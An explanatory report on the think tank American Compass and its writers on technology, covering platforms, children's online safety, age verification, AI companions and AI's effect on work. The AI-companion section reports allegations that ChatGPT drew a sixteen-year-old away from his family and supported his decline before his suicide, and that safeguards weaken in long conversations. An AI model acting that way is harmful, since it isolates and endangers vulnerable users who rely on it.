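# American Compass writers on technology and AI

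## American Compass, its journal Commonplace and the people who write on technology

American Compass is a conservative think tank in Washington, D.C. Oren Cass, a former management consultant and adviser to Mitt Romney's presidential campaigns, founded it in 2020 because he thought the American right had come to treat free markets as an end in themselves. Much of its work is on trade, labor, taxes and finance, but it also covers technology, starting with online platforms and now including artificial intelligence (AI). The most important people in its technology work are Cass; Chris Griswold, the policy director; Brad Littlejohn, the program director; and Wells King, the founding research director, who later went into government. Outside academics, lawyers and policy analysts also write for it.

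### Origins and outlets

Cass described the founding of American Compass in the letter that opens its 2024 annual report. He wrote that conservative think tanks and editorial pages offered only tax cuts, deregulation and free trade, and that they accused doubters of socialism. He wanted an economic policy that put "family, community, and industry" first. King told Daniel Tenreiro of *National Review*, who interviewed him about the new group, that it aimed to return to "an older sense of what economics is for." The model was Henry Clay's "American System," a nineteenth-century program of tariffs and public support for domestic industry, according to InfluenceWatch's *American Compass*, a profile from the Capital Research Center, which opposes much of what the group stands for.

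American Compass has always been small. The American Conservative found six employees in a converted yoga studio. By June 2025 it had about ten, in a proper office, and a budget that had just passed $2 million, Emily Brooks reported in The Hill's *This small but influential think tank is charting a controversial course*. Other conservative think tanks in Washington spend tens or hundreds of millions. But American Compass has connections in government. Cass told Brooks that its membership program had more than 250 policy professionals, dozens of them in the Trump administration. In remarks at the group's 2025 gala, which American Compass published, Vice President JD Vance said he may have first met Secretary of State Marco Rubio in a Senate conference room with Cass.

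The group publishes policy papers, such as *Stop Selling the Rope*, on chip sales to China, and themed collections, in which several writers take up one question. *Lost in the Super Market* deals with digital markets, and *For Whom the Machine Toils* with AI and work. The podcast went weekly in 2024. That summer Cass handed the running of the organization to Abigail Ball and became chief economist. American Compass explained the change in *Announcing new hires and initiatives to expand Compass’s reach and impact* as a way to give him more time for research and writing. His newsletter, *Understanding America*, started on the day of that announcement.

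The magazine *Commonplace* followed in January 2025. Helen Andrews, then its features editor, previewed the first pieces, due "later this month," in the January 3 episode of American Compass' podcast, *The New Right's New Home with Helen Andrews* (2025). Andrews is no longer on the staff list. Haisten Willis is now the editor, and Drew Holden is managing editor. Willis is a former White House reporter for the Washington Examiner, according to that paper's *Haisten Willis*.

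In the annual report, Cass presented *Commonplace* as a common place where the right's factions, and "thoughtful interlocutors" from elsewhere, could argue. But he announced it to his newsletter readers as "the flagship publication of the coalition" that now anchors the American right. These aims don't quite fit together, but the magazine tries both to guide the coalition and to print people who disagree with its owner. An article's appearance there is therefore weak evidence of what American Compass itself believes.

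### The writers

Cass worked at the consulting firm Bain & Company from 2005 to 2015 and earned a law degree from Harvard during that time, according to the Karsh Institute's biography, *Oren Cass*. He worked on both of Romney's presidential campaigns and became domestic-policy director of the second. He then joined the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, and in 2018 published *The Once and Future Worker*, a book about judging economic policy by work rather than consumption. He still approaches technology this way, asking what it does to jobs and to the people who hold them. He also writes opinion columns for the *Financial Times* and the *New York Times*.

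Griswold advised the Senate small business committee from 2019 and worked for Rubio in 2020 and 2021. He became policy director at American Compass in 2021 and still holds the post. *GRISWOLD, Chris*, a career summary from RIETI, the Japanese research institute where he is a nonresident fellow, also lists a master of divinity degree from Princeton Theological Seminary and a 2024–25 fellowship at Rutgers named for Louis Kelso, the lawyer who devised the employee stock ownership plan. Griswold has worked on children's online safety longer than on any other technology subject.

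Littlejohn writes about children and AI, and about how technology affects character and family life. He came to American Compass from the Ethics and Public Policy Center, a Washington institute with a religious and socially conservative bent. In 2025 his title was director of programs and education. American Compass' *Our Mission* now lists him as "Program Director and Policy Advisor."

King's career is the most political. Before American Compass he was a consultant at McKinsey and an adviser to Senator Mike Lee on the Joint Economic Committee. The HR Policy Association's *Wells King*, a conference biography from September 2022, still lists him as research director. He then became senior policy adviser to Vance in the Senate, according to Policy Soapbox's *White House Staff*, a directory of appointments. Vance took his seat in January 2023, and King's financial disclosure, in ProPublica's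 *Wells King*, lists him as a research fellow at the law firm Boyden Gray PLLC from August 2024 to January 2025. He must therefore have held the Senate job mostly or wholly between January 2023 and August 2024. In January 2025 the White House picked him as a special assistant to the president for domestic policy, covering social issues. His writing for American Compass on digital platforms therefore predates his work for Vance and the White House and is not a guide to administration policy.

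American Compass also has an advisory board of outside experts. Its technology members include Matthew Crawford of the University of Virginia, Clare Morell of the Ethics and Public Policy Center and Joel Thayer of the Digital Progress Institute.

### Four terms and the conservatives who dispute them

Cass uses "market fundamentalism" to mean the belief that free markets, left alone, reliably produce good social results. If a furniture plant closes because imports cost less, a market fundamentalist expects the workers to find jobs about as good and the town to recover without help from policy. The label is polemical, and few people would accept it. A libertarian economist would more likely make the weaker claim that markets do fail but governments tend to make the failure worse. Cass partly allows for this. He told The Hill that critics at the libertarian Cato Institute and the conservative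 American Enterprise Institute (AEI) are "thoughtful scholars" with principled disagreements. The term better fits the kind of politics he recalled from a 2011 Republican primary debate, when every candidate declined to support a deal of ten dollars in spending cuts for each dollar of new taxes.

Financialization, in the narrow sense, means managing firms as assets that yield cash rather than as organizations of people that produce things. For example, a manufacturer might spend its profits on buying back its own shares while its machines wear out. People also use the word more loosely, for how large a part banks and investment funds play in the economy, and InfluenceWatch reports the group's complaint in this looser sense. The two are related, but an argument about one doesn't establish the other, because a country can have both a large financial sector and well-run factories.

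The term most relevant to technology is permissionless innovation, the policy of letting new technology reach the public without prior approval and dealing with harms afterwards. For example, a social network can let in anyone who types a plausible birth date, years before lawmakers ask what it does to children. In *Tech*, its overview of the subject, American Compass accepts that this policy made some sense in the 1990s, when the internet was small and nobody knew what it would become. It objects to continuing the policy now that the start-ups have become the world's most valuable corporations. The harms it cites include children's access to pornography, "gig" platforms that turn steady jobs into on-demand work, and investors who buy homes to rent out as hotel rooms.

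The overview relies on a comparison with early industrialization, when children made up half of textile workers and a third of coal miners. The comparison is a useful reminder that societies can tolerate a harm for decades and later find it shocking, but it is weaker as evidence about the present. Historians can count child miners and measure falling wages and heights, but claims such as the group's statement that "our attention spans are getting shorter" are much harder to verify.

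Worker power means workers' ability to influence pay, conditions and the use of technology, whether through unions, board seats, ownership or a tight labor market. Warehouse staff, for example, have it if they can bargain over the software that sets their shifts. In a September 2020 statement, American Compass called for the "reform and reinvigoration" of unions and collective bargaining. Rubio and Vance both signed it. The signatories wanted ways of organizing outside the system that the National Labor Relations Board, the federal labor regulator, oversees. Michael Watson of the Capital Research Center replied that American unions are firmly on the left and moving further that way, and that the group had no workable alternative to them. His second objection is harder to answer than his first. The signatories also wanted to change existing unions, but a new form of worker organization needs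 a legal design and employers who will deal with it.

Free-market conservatives dislike nearly all of this. Americans for Tax Reform, an anti-tax lobby, sent interns to an American Compass event to hand out leaflets likening Cass to the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren. On technology, the sharper contrast is with conservatives who think progress is worth the disruption it brings. One is James Pethokoukis, who writes on economics for AEI. In *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement*, Pethokoukis (2026) treats calls for a permanent ban on "superintelligence" as the inevitable product of an aversion to risk and disruption found across the political spectrum. He is criticizing the abundance movement, whose members want government to clear the way for more housing and energy, rather than American Compass, but his disagreement with American Compass is still plain. He starts from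 the gains that come with economic dynamism, while American Compass, writing about children online, puts "growth" and "innovation" in quotation marks and tells policymakers to worry about childhood instead.

Roughly, the group wants more technology in factories and more restraint on phones, and most of the hard cases in AI fall somewhere between the two. It endorsed a bill to subsidize American chip factories, and it has published the AI policy writer Dean W. Ball on how AI could help rebuild American industry. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the pro-technology right, sits on its advisory board.

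### The money

Critics on the right also complain that left-leaning foundations pay for much of this. The funding itself isn't in dispute. The Hewlett Foundation disclosed six grants worth more than $1.9 million between 2020 and 2023, and the Omidyar Network, the philanthropy of eBay's founder, listed $500,000, by InfluenceWatch's count. American Compass took in about $4.4 million from 2020 through 2022, so Hewlett has been a major donor. For 2024, the Pinpoint Policy Institute (2026), a hostile source, counted at least $1.7 million from liberal foundations, including the Rockefeller Foundation, and put that at about 65 percent of contributions. Those figures imply total contributions of around $2.6 million, which is consistent with the budget Cass gave. Donors from the right have also contributed, including the Thomas D. Klingenstein Fund and DonorsTrust.

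In a press statement titled *ICYMI*, the anti-tax campaign group Club for Growth accused Cass of using progressive money to lobby against extending President Trump's tax cuts. The group's president, David McIntosh, said American Compass would never be "a legitimate voice in Republican policy circles." That prediction now looks wrong. Vance and Rubio were on the program of American Compass's gala in June 2025, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke with Cass on stage a year later.

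When Fox News pressed Cass on the funding, he attacked "anti-tax zealots" and said that American Compass believes in limited government and in paying for it, rather than leaving the bill to the next generation. That didn't answer the question about donors. A better reply would have been that his 2018 book came out before American Compass existed, so Hewlett and Omidyar found a man who already held these views. The Hewlett Foundation's *Modern conservatism’s role in replacing neoliberalism*, which includes an interview with Cass, explains that the foundation funds people who want to replace neoliberalism, meaning roughly the pro-market consensus of the past few decades. The grants probably explain the group's size better than its opinions. They may well affect its choice of subjects, since a small organization that gets most of its income from a few foundations has reason to work on what those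 foundations care about, but a list of grants can't show whether that has happened.

### Who speaks for American Compass

American Compass takes positions in its own name in its issue overviews, policy papers and formal statements, such as *Five Principles of Tech Governance*. Cass's newspaper columns and newsletter are his own, though the organization promotes the newsletter and reprints the openings of its essays. The group sometimes adopts a staff member's outside work as its own. Griswold's article "Protecting Children from Social Media" appeared in *National Affairs*, and the group now presents it in its technology overview as part of what "we" have done.

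In May 2025 Littlejohn signed the National Declaration on AI and Kids' Safety, a petition for product liability and independent audits of AI products that children use. InfluenceWatch lists this under American Compass's political views, but the only evidence it gives is one employee's signature.

Outside contributors speak for American Compass even less. Its podcast guests have included Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, and the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna, and nobody would mistake their opinions for the organization's. A political ally's opinions are easier to mistake for its own. Senator Josh Hawley opened the June 2026 gala with a speech on AI, which American Compass posted on its website, but the views in it are Hawley's.

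## Platforms, children and AI companions

Much of American Compass's writing on technology depends on an argument about friction, meaning the effort, delay and personal contact once involved in hiring a worker, finding a date or buying pornography. Economists usually count friction as a cost, and the writers agree that it often is, but they think some of it also protected people. For example, a man who met his girlfriend through her cousin, rather than through an app, had to answer to the cousin if he treated her badly. The writers first applied this idea to markets and have since extended it to children's lives online and to chatbots that offer friendship.

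### Three markets with less friction

American Compass first made the argument at length in *Lost in the Super Market* (2021), a collection of essays, unsigned primers and recorded discussions. In the foreword, *Governing After a Revolution*, Cass separates the complaints about "Big Tech" into monopoly, control over political speech, and what he calls the Super Market, a market that works with unprecedented efficiency and reaches into parts of life that used to be outside the market. He argues that lawmakers have long experience with the first two and very little with the third. Much of Washington was then arguing about Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, but Cass considers it a minor provision whose reform would bring little relief.

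The collection covers gig work, attention and personal data, and pairs a more worried writer with a less worried one on each.

Gig work means single tasks or rides that an app assigns or advertises. *Frictionless Exchange*, an American Compass primer, warns that a market in single tasks doesn't give employers the reason that lasting jobs did to train people and provide health insurance. The primer's figures are less alarming. In 2018, JPMorgan Chase found online-platform activity in 1.6 percent of the bank accounts it studied in a given month, although that share had quadrupled in five years. Studies of Uber and Lyft drivers put their earnings at $16 to $21 an hour before expenses, or about $9 after. Very few drivers worked full-time. On Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, the median worker made less than $2 an hour.

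Neil Chilson, then at the Charles Koch Institute, defends the platforms in American Compass' *Freedom from Market Frictions*. He points out that 46 percent of freelancers say they couldn't work at all if they couldn't freelance, and that gig workers lack health insurance largely because the tax code favors insurance bought through an employer. He adds that regular hours and a predictable income conflict with the flexibility that draws people to the work. His argument works well for a mother who drives while her children are at school, but less well for someone who wants a steady job and can't find one. The primer cites federal figures in which temps, contractors and on-call workers preferred ordinary jobs by about two to one. These figures show a real problem for some workers in 2021, but hardly a general conversion of stable jobs into gigs.

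In the attention economy, media companies earn money from the time people spend with their products rather than from the products' usefulness. In *How Technology Has Changed Our Jobs, Our Privacy, And Our Brains*, King describes how designers test versions of a page to see which holds people longer, remove natural stopping points with autoplay and endless scrolling, and send notifications to bring people back. He admits that most users would pay $25 to $50 a year for the services. He also repeats the claim that the average attention span has fallen to eight seconds, below a goldfish's, a figure that circulated for years without a traceable study to support it. Matthew Crawford thinks that firms which harvest attention weaken people's capacity to govern themselves. Peter Suderman of the libertarian magazine *Reason* sees in this concern the same paternalism that earlier critics directed at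 older media.

In American Compass' *Selling the Digital Soul*, King argues against relying on informed consent to protect privacy, as most proposals do. People can't give it in practice, because reading the privacy policy of every website they visit would take about 25 days a year. Even if they could, he thinks they would give up their data for very little. When Delta offered facial recognition that saved under two seconds at boarding, fewer than 2 percent of travelers opted out. King concludes that the harm is collective. Each person may gain from a feed that predicts his tastes, but the country ends up with fewer shared experiences and people who feel less responsible for their own choices. He wants limits on who may collect data and for what purposes, but doesn't say what those limits should be, and he concedes that the effects are "gradual and subjective." Alec Stapp of the Progressive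 Policy Institute takes the other side, favoring data collection that benefits both users and innovators.

That essay is the only one in the collection credited to King alone. He also moderated the discussions of gig work and attention, and debated Stapp in the third one. His op-ed adapts the primers, so he probably contributed a lot to them too, but they are unsigned.

### The Five Principles

The collection ends with American Compass' *Five Principles of Tech Governance*. Griswold and King wrote it with a third author, almost certainly Cass. The principles are:

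1. Protect children. The authors liken interactive platforms to alcohol rather than sugary soda, and think parents have the main responsibility but can't manage alone.
2. Keep part of each citizen's life private from companies and the state. Nobody should have to surrender personal data to take part in public life.
3. Keep people in charge of algorithms. If a decision affects someone's rights or livelihood, a human being should exercise judgment and be able to explain it.
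4. Stop companies from tailoring products to people who didn't ask for it, using information they didn't choose to disclose. The authors consider this manipulative, and they blame it for sorting citizens into like-minded groups.
5. Apply American law to everyone who does business in the American market, wherever the company or its servers may be.

These are aims, and a legislator would still have to write the rules. The first two are also hard to achieve together, because a website can't treat children differently without finding out who is a child, and the obvious ways of finding out require everyone to hand over more information. Griswold has worked on this problem more than anyone else at American Compass.

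### Griswold on social media and child labor

Griswold (2022) begins *Protecting Children from Social Media* with a fire at a Massachusetts cotton mill in 1874 that killed between 20 and 40 girls, most of them under 14. Respectable people then thought child labor was inevitable, useful and none of the government's business. Reformers first called for a minimum age for factory workers in 1836, and federal law set one in 1938. Griswold thinks the country is repeating the mistake with social media.

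His first premise is that social media does serious harm. He cites the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's observation that hospital admissions for self-harm among girls aged 10 to 14 doubled between 2010 and 2014, as teenage social life moved online. He also cites leaked Instagram research that found the app made body-image problems worse for one in three teenage girls.

Griswold argues that the companies won't fix this because children's attention is what they sell. Children on a platform resemble workers more than customers, since they produce the posts that keep other children watching. Parents can't fix it either. In a 2020 survey, 80 percent of parents had set rules on phones and social media, but a time limit doesn't change how an app works, and a child whose parents forbid social media altogether loses touch with her friends. Americans already keep children out of bars and sex shops, and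 unknown adults out of elementary schools, so he sees the lack of supervision online as an odd exception.

The evidence of harm is the most disputed part of the argument. The Market Institute, a free-market advocacy group, calls the science flimsy. Griswold replies that lawmakers never have certainty and should act when the benefits probably outweigh the drawbacks. He compares demands for proof to the tobacco industry's habit of calling for more research. But the tobacco companies were disputing a link that researchers had established by several methods, while much of Griswold's evidence consists of two trends that coincide and teenagers' opinions about what caused their troubles. Some of the most striking Instagram figures, including the one in ten who traced their depression to the app, come from teenagers who had all had a recent mental or emotional problem, so they are weak evidence about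 teenagers in general. His standard of proof is reasonable for a measure that imposes little burden, such as a ban on advertising targeted at children, but a measure that burdens every adult needs stronger evidence.

The child-labor comparison also supports stronger measures than he proposes. He admires an anonymous letter-writer who said, after the fire, "Take the children out of the mills," but he doesn't propose taking children off social media. He concedes that they use it to talk to family, cheer themselves up and sometimes escape abuse, and he wants to keep those uses. His main design proposal is to stop platforms from showing children's pictures to a wide audience, because he thinks the worst pressure comes from posting photographs and waiting to be judged. He would also fine companies each time they show a child certain harmful content. He later backed the Kids Online Safety Act,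 a bipartisan bill that would legally require platforms to act in the interests of the minors who use them.

### Who checks a user's age, and who learns what

All of this depends on age verification. Griswold dislikes the usual methods. Uploading a driver's license or scanning a face gives personal data to companies that already have too much, and letting a platform guess ages from behavior rewards the firms that watch people most closely. He would have the federal government do the checking, because it already knows when people were born. The steps are clearest in American Compass' *Online Age Verification*:

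1. A woman types her Social Security number into a government website.
2. The Social Security Administration sends a temporary code to her phone or email.
3. She gives the code to the social network.
4. The network submits the code to the government's database and hears back only whether she is above the required age.

The network doesn't get her name or birth date from this exchange. It is less clear what the government learns. *An Online Age-Verification System* (American Compass, 2022) calls the code anonymous, and Griswold writes that no further personal data need reach the government. But the agency sends the code to a person it has identified and later gets the same code back from a website. It could compile a list of the sites she joins unless it deletes the link between her and the code or uses cryptography that prevents it from making one. The four steps alone don't prevent this,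 and they don't stop an older brother from giving his code to a twelve-year-old.

Civil libertarians object to the whole approach. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), a digital-rights group, argues that age checks endanger everyone's privacy and anonymity and keep people from lawful and sometimes life-saving material. Writing about a proposed federal pilot program, EFF warned that Congress could later extend such a system to other uses. It cited the Social Security number, which was created for a retirement program and became a nearly universal identifier. This is an awkward precedent for Griswold, whose system starts with that number. Reason's *These Senators Want the Federal Government To Verify Your Age Online* argues that such mandates also violate the right to speak anonymously.

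Some of his allies would put the check elsewhere. The Ethics and Public Policy Center (2025) would start with the phone or computer, since Apple, Google and Microsoft already verify people's identities for purchases and security. This would avoid a new federal system but give more responsibility to the largest technology companies. Griswold had warned against leaving such decisions to firms with money at stake.

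### The Texas ruling

In 2022 Griswold predicted that the courts might become more willing to allow age limits online. The Supreme Court had struck down parts of an earlier law in 1997, but two justices wrote that "zoning" the internet into adult and child areas could be constitutional once the technology existed. Griswold was partly right. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornography sites check users' ages with identification or transaction records, as the legal site Lawfare reports.

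The ruling doesn't settle the question for social media. Children have no constitutional right to see pornography, but they may lawfully read most of what people post on social networks, and judges have blocked several state laws on social media and app stores. The judge in an Arkansas case compared that state's law to checking identification at the door of a shopping mall because there is a bar inside. *The First Amendment Protects Kids from Big Tech*, from the Institute for Family Studies, replies that social media is the bar. Griswold, in *Protecting Children Online Is a Worthwhile Endeavor*, answers a similar objection by saying that a place doesn't escape regulation by being everywhere.

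Griswold concedes that children use these services to talk to their grandmothers and find help. That supports the judge's comparison, because it means the services are partly like bookstores and not only like bars. His narrower idea of limiting what platforms do with children's photographs would let children keep using the services. It would still face a free-speech challenge, since the photographs are the children's own expression.

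Other countries have gone further. Britain's Online Safety Act took effect in the summer of 2025, and Australia barred children under 16 from social media soon afterwards.

### Healing and hacking

Littlejohn starts from human nature rather than from markets. *Stop Hacking Humans*, published in The New Atlantis in January 2025, is the fullest statement of his view. Mars Hill Audio's *A New Atlantis Partner Feature* (2025) credits Clare Morell as co-author, and the magazine also lists the essay under Emma Waters of the Heritage Foundation. Littlejohn's biography in the magazine places him at the Ethics and Public Policy Center, so the essay isn't an American Compass position.

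The authors say that technology heals when it helps a person's ordinary capacities recover or work properly. It "hacks" when it satisfies a desire by bypassing those capacities, which brings relief now and damage later. A painkiller is a sensible shortcut while an injury mends, but a lifetime on oxycodone means giving up on getting better. Video calls with grandparents are good until they replace visits. For the same reason, the authors object to handing a toddler an iPad to end a tantrum, since the child doesn't learn to calm himself, and to pornography, which offers sex without the work of courtship. They also apply the distinction to in vitro fertilization, because it produces a pregnancy without curing the infertility, though many readers who agree about the iPad will disagree with them here.

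The distinction is useful because it directs attention to what a tool replaces, but it has trouble with substitutes that people need permanently. A diabetic who injects insulin every day never recovers the use of his pancreas, and nobody thinks he has hacked his nature. To exclude cases like his, the authors must show that a substitute causes long-term harm. That is a question for evidence, and they conclude too much from theirs. They cite a 2023 study in which middle-school students who often checked social media showed different brain development over time, and they write as though the checking had caused the difference. Children who were already more sensitive to social approval might check more.

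Other critics of technology have noticed a related weakness. The Ethics and Public Policy Center's *Human Nature Isn't Enough* (2025) examines whether appeals to human nature persuade anyone who doesn't already share the view behind them.

### AI companions

An AI companion is a chatbot that people use, or companies sell, for friendship, romance or emotional support. Littlejohn begins "A Helper Corresponding to Him," his essay on the subject for the Christian magazine *Mere Orthodoxy*, with the line in Genesis that it is not good for man to be alone. He accuses technology companies of selling a cure for a loneliness they helped to cause, and calls the cure a "hack of human nature." He cites a global study in which 42 percent of adults regularly used chatbots for emotional support or friendship.

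That figure covers very different habits. It could include someone who asks a chatbot how to make up with her sister, which is an attempt to repair a human relationship. OpenAI has published a much smaller figure for possible dependence, which is more worrying. It estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. That came to about 1.2 million of its 800 million users, according to First Things' *The Twisted Consequences of Chatbots*. The two figures are compatible because the first measures a kind of use, not dependence.

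A housebound widower of eighty whose friends have mostly died might talk to a chatbot for an hour every evening. Littlejohn could object that the chatbot makes it easier for the man's son to stop calling and for his church to stop visiting, which may happen and would be a real loss. But if nobody is going to call, taking away the chatbot would only make him lonelier. Doctors give lasting pain relief to patients who won't recover, so the painkiller comparison seems to support letting this man use the chatbot. It is a much stronger argument against chatbot use by a lonely man of twenty-five who could meet people but finds the chatbot less trouble. To tell the harmful cases from the harmless ones, researchers would have to find out whether people see more or less of others after they start using a companion, which the 42 percent figure doesn't measure.

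Apart from replacing friends, chatbots may also endanger users' safety. The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at sixteen, allege that ChatGPT drew him away from his family and supported his decline. OpenAI says the chatbot directed him to outside help more than 100 times. The company has also admitted that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, the kind companion chatbots are meant for. An age check would not protect adults such as the widower, but product liability might, because it would give companies a reason to fix such failures for users of any age. In May 2025 a Florida judge let a product-liability claim against the chatbot company character.ai go forward, and in January 2026 character.ai and Google settled five cases brought by families.

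One of Griswold's premises about children and social media doesn't apply to AI companions. A girl who stays off Instagram misses what her classmates are doing there, but her classmates' use of chatbots doesn't increase her need for one. Parents should therefore find it easier to refuse a companion than a social media account, if they know about it. They may not, since a child can use the same chatbot for homework and for comfort.

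### AI in schools

Littlejohn is also skeptical of AI in the classroom and sees little evidence that it helps children learn. His distinction between healing and hacking suggests that its value may depend on the tool. An AI tutor that gives a pupil a hint and makes her finish the fraction problem herself exercises an ordinary capacity, while a chatbot that writes her essay bypasses one.

It also matters whether pupils use the tool. If they seldom open a tutor their school provides, weak test scores would be a good reason not to buy the software, since they are a fair measure of what a school gets by providing it. But they wouldn't show that the tutor can't help a child whose teacher makes her use it.

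## Whether AI helps or harms workers

American Compass' *For Whom the Machine Toils* (2025), a collection of essays and conversations, argues that whether workers gain from a new technology depends mostly on policy and bargaining power rather than on the technology itself. The writers disagree with both union activists who treat machines as a threat and libertarians who treat unions as an obstacle to progress. The left-leaning Economic Policy Institute makes nearly the same case in *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*.

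### Widgets and stockings

In his American Compass essay "Two Cheers for Automation," Cass explains the idea with an imaginary device that halves the time it takes to make a widget. A factory that needed two shifts to make 10,000 widgets a day would now need only one. The owner could send half the workers home, or keep both shifts and make 20,000 widgets a day.

Cass points out that people's reactions depend on what they imagine the device to be. If they picture a robotic arm, they call it automation and fear for jobs, but if they picture a half-hour training exercise before the shift, they call it better skills and nobody complains that it destroys jobs. The arithmetic is the same in both cases. Someone also has to pay for the device, and whatever gain remains can go to wages or profits.

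But the owner can only make 20,000 widgets if somebody will buy them. Griswold addresses this in his foreword for American Compass with a passage from the classical economist David Ricardo. If better machinery lets the same workers make four times as many stockings but demand only doubles, the trade needs half its workers. In any industry, the share of jobs that remain is the factor by which sales grow divided by the factor by which output per worker grows.

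Ricardo at first thought the discharged workers would be fine, because their employer would use his capital to make something else and hire just as many people to do it. In 1821 he changed his mind and concluded that an employer could keep up his profits without hiring anyone back.

Griswold and Cass think American firms now have strong incentives to do this. Cass blames financialization for making a smaller payroll a goal in itself, and cites Wells Fargo, which celebrated 20 straight quarters of falling employment. He wants tariffs and limits on immigration, so that firms have to meet American demand with American workers and make those workers more productive.

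A tariff could help a widget factory whose customers now buy imports. It would do little for a company that answers customer complaints, because it wouldn't increase the number of complaints. Workers' bargaining power can affect how a firm shares its gains and how gently it cuts jobs, but the number of jobs left depends largely on demand.

Marty Manley, a former union organizer and assistant labor secretary, comes close to admitting this in "Worker Power in the Age of AI," also for American Compass. When solar power got cheaper, sales and jobs both grew rapidly, but cheaper food barely raised demand, so the country needed fewer farmers. The effect can also reverse. Cash machines reduced the number of tellers in each bank branch, but banks opened more branches, and the total number of tellers doubled to about 600,000 between 1970 and 2010. Then customers started banking on their phones, and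 by 2024 there were about 347,000 full-time tellers. Finance has hardly any union members, so bargaining power seems unlikely to explain the rise or the fall.

### Why Cass expects slow change

Cass's main complaint about automation is that America has too little of it. He writes that construction productivity has been falling for 50 years and factory productivity for the past decade, while Korea, Germany and China install robots faster. He suspects AI will disappoint in the same way. In 2025, he thought, "assuming that AI is having no effect on anything" gave the most accurate predictions.

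Cass gives four reasons. First, people overrate new inventions and take old ones such as electricity for granted. Even in the decades of cars and computers, American output per person never grew faster than 2.5 percent a year for long. Second, deployment is slow. Fifty years after Edison showed a generator lighting a bulb, fewer than one in ten American farms had electricity. Third, most jobs contain many tasks, and a machine usually takes over only some of them. Fourth, new technology creates new work. Cass imagines a truck driver who now oversees self-driving trucks for part of the day, unloads them for the rest, earns more and gets home for dinner.

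The arithmetic from the stocking example also applies to the truck example. If one person oversees a fleet, he does work that used to take several drivers, so the other drivers will keep their jobs only if there are many more trucks on the road or a lot of unloading to do.

To put numbers on "slow," Cass uses the economist Tyler Cowen's guess that AI might add a quarter to half a percentage point to annual growth. Output per worker doubles in 47 years at 1.5 percent annual growth and in 39 years at 1.8 percent. Even for AI to let half of today's workers produce everything the country now makes within 25 years, productivity would have to grow by "just 2.8%" a year, though Cass does call that an unprecedented disruption.

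The sums are right, but they describe an average over the whole economy, so they offer little reassurance to workers in a particular occupation, such as copywriters. Suppose that occupations with 3 percent of all workers lost half their jobs in three years while producing as much as before. Productivity in the whole economy would rise by about half a percentage point a year, which is within Cowen's modest forecast, but more than two million Americans would have lost their jobs.

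Cass had doubted AI's judgment before the collection came out, in a newsletter that American Compass excerpted. He wrote it when OpenAI's newest model was o1. Someone had emailed him a complicated tariff scheme generated by an AI model. The model's output included the suggestion that adjusting for shipping costs might make Chinese citizens see American tariffs as more legitimate. Cass thought this imitated rigor without any grasp of politics, and that people who expected AI to replace human judgment didn't understand what judgment was. He was right about the tariff scheme, but one bad answer is weak evidence about AI's judgment in general.

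### The forecast a year later

So far the labor market has behaved roughly as Cass expected. Unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, although hiring had stalled, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years, according to RealClearBooks' *Work Will Always Matter*. That period does not end until 2030.

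In *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), Fortune reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026. That is about 59,000 a year, while the private sector, by Manley's figures, adds and removes 25 to 30 million jobs a year. Goldman also estimates that construction tied to data centers has 319,000 more jobs than its earlier trend would predict.

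The layoff count is a rough measure, though. An executive who has hired too many people may prefer to attribute layoffs to AI, and outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is true. Brookings reports that Meta attributed its cut of 8,000 jobs in May 2026 to AI. The count also misses firms that quietly stop hiring graduates, since they announce no layoffs. Research on exposed occupations is also mixed. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes one study that found unemployment rose less for workers more exposed to AI, and another that found job postings fell more in exposed occupations, though that decline began in 2022.

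Cass's view of what AI can do has aged much worse. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues (October 2025) introduced it in *Remote Labor Index*, a month after the collection appeared, the best agent scored 2.5 percent. Anthropic (November 2026), in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, reported 41.3 percent for its new model. That is too high to dismiss as "froth," although AI still failed most of the projects and a freelance project isn't a whole job.

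His evidence about programmers is out of date too. He relied on a study by the evaluation group METR in which AI tended to make programmers slower. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The developers doubled the number of code changes they proposed, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. Their real output may have less than doubled, since developers under such an order might split their work into smaller pieces, but it is unlikely to have fallen.

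A second study supports Cass's view more. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and downloads didn't keep pace (*AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, MIT Sloan, September 2026). Cass would predict this if writing code is only one of the tasks involved in selling software. Rinehart (2026) made a similar point about the wider economy when he told a Senate committee that large gains on single tasks don't automatically raise a firm's productivity or its wages.

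Cass's own productivity test is less useful. He observed that productivity in mid-2025 exactly matched what the Congressional Budget Office had expected in early 2020, before ChatGPT. But the pandemic came in between, so a small boost from AI could have offset losses elsewhere. The comparison also ends before most of the jump in the Remote Labor Index.

Cass's best argument now is that deployment is slow. AEI's *The End of Work?* lists the causes inside large organizations, including security reviews, budgets and training, and quotes Amodei on the gap between what AI can do and how fast it spreads. This is less reassuring than Cass's 2025 argument that AI couldn't do the work, because a delay eventually ends.

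Cass called AI's effect on white-collar work an open question and allowed that technology might threaten workers in a world of 10 percent annual growth, the test that Microsoft's Satya Nadella proposed. At a Harvard conference in December 2025, he talked about wage subsidies and the value of work. Covit's account in *Work in the Age of AI* includes no revised forecast.

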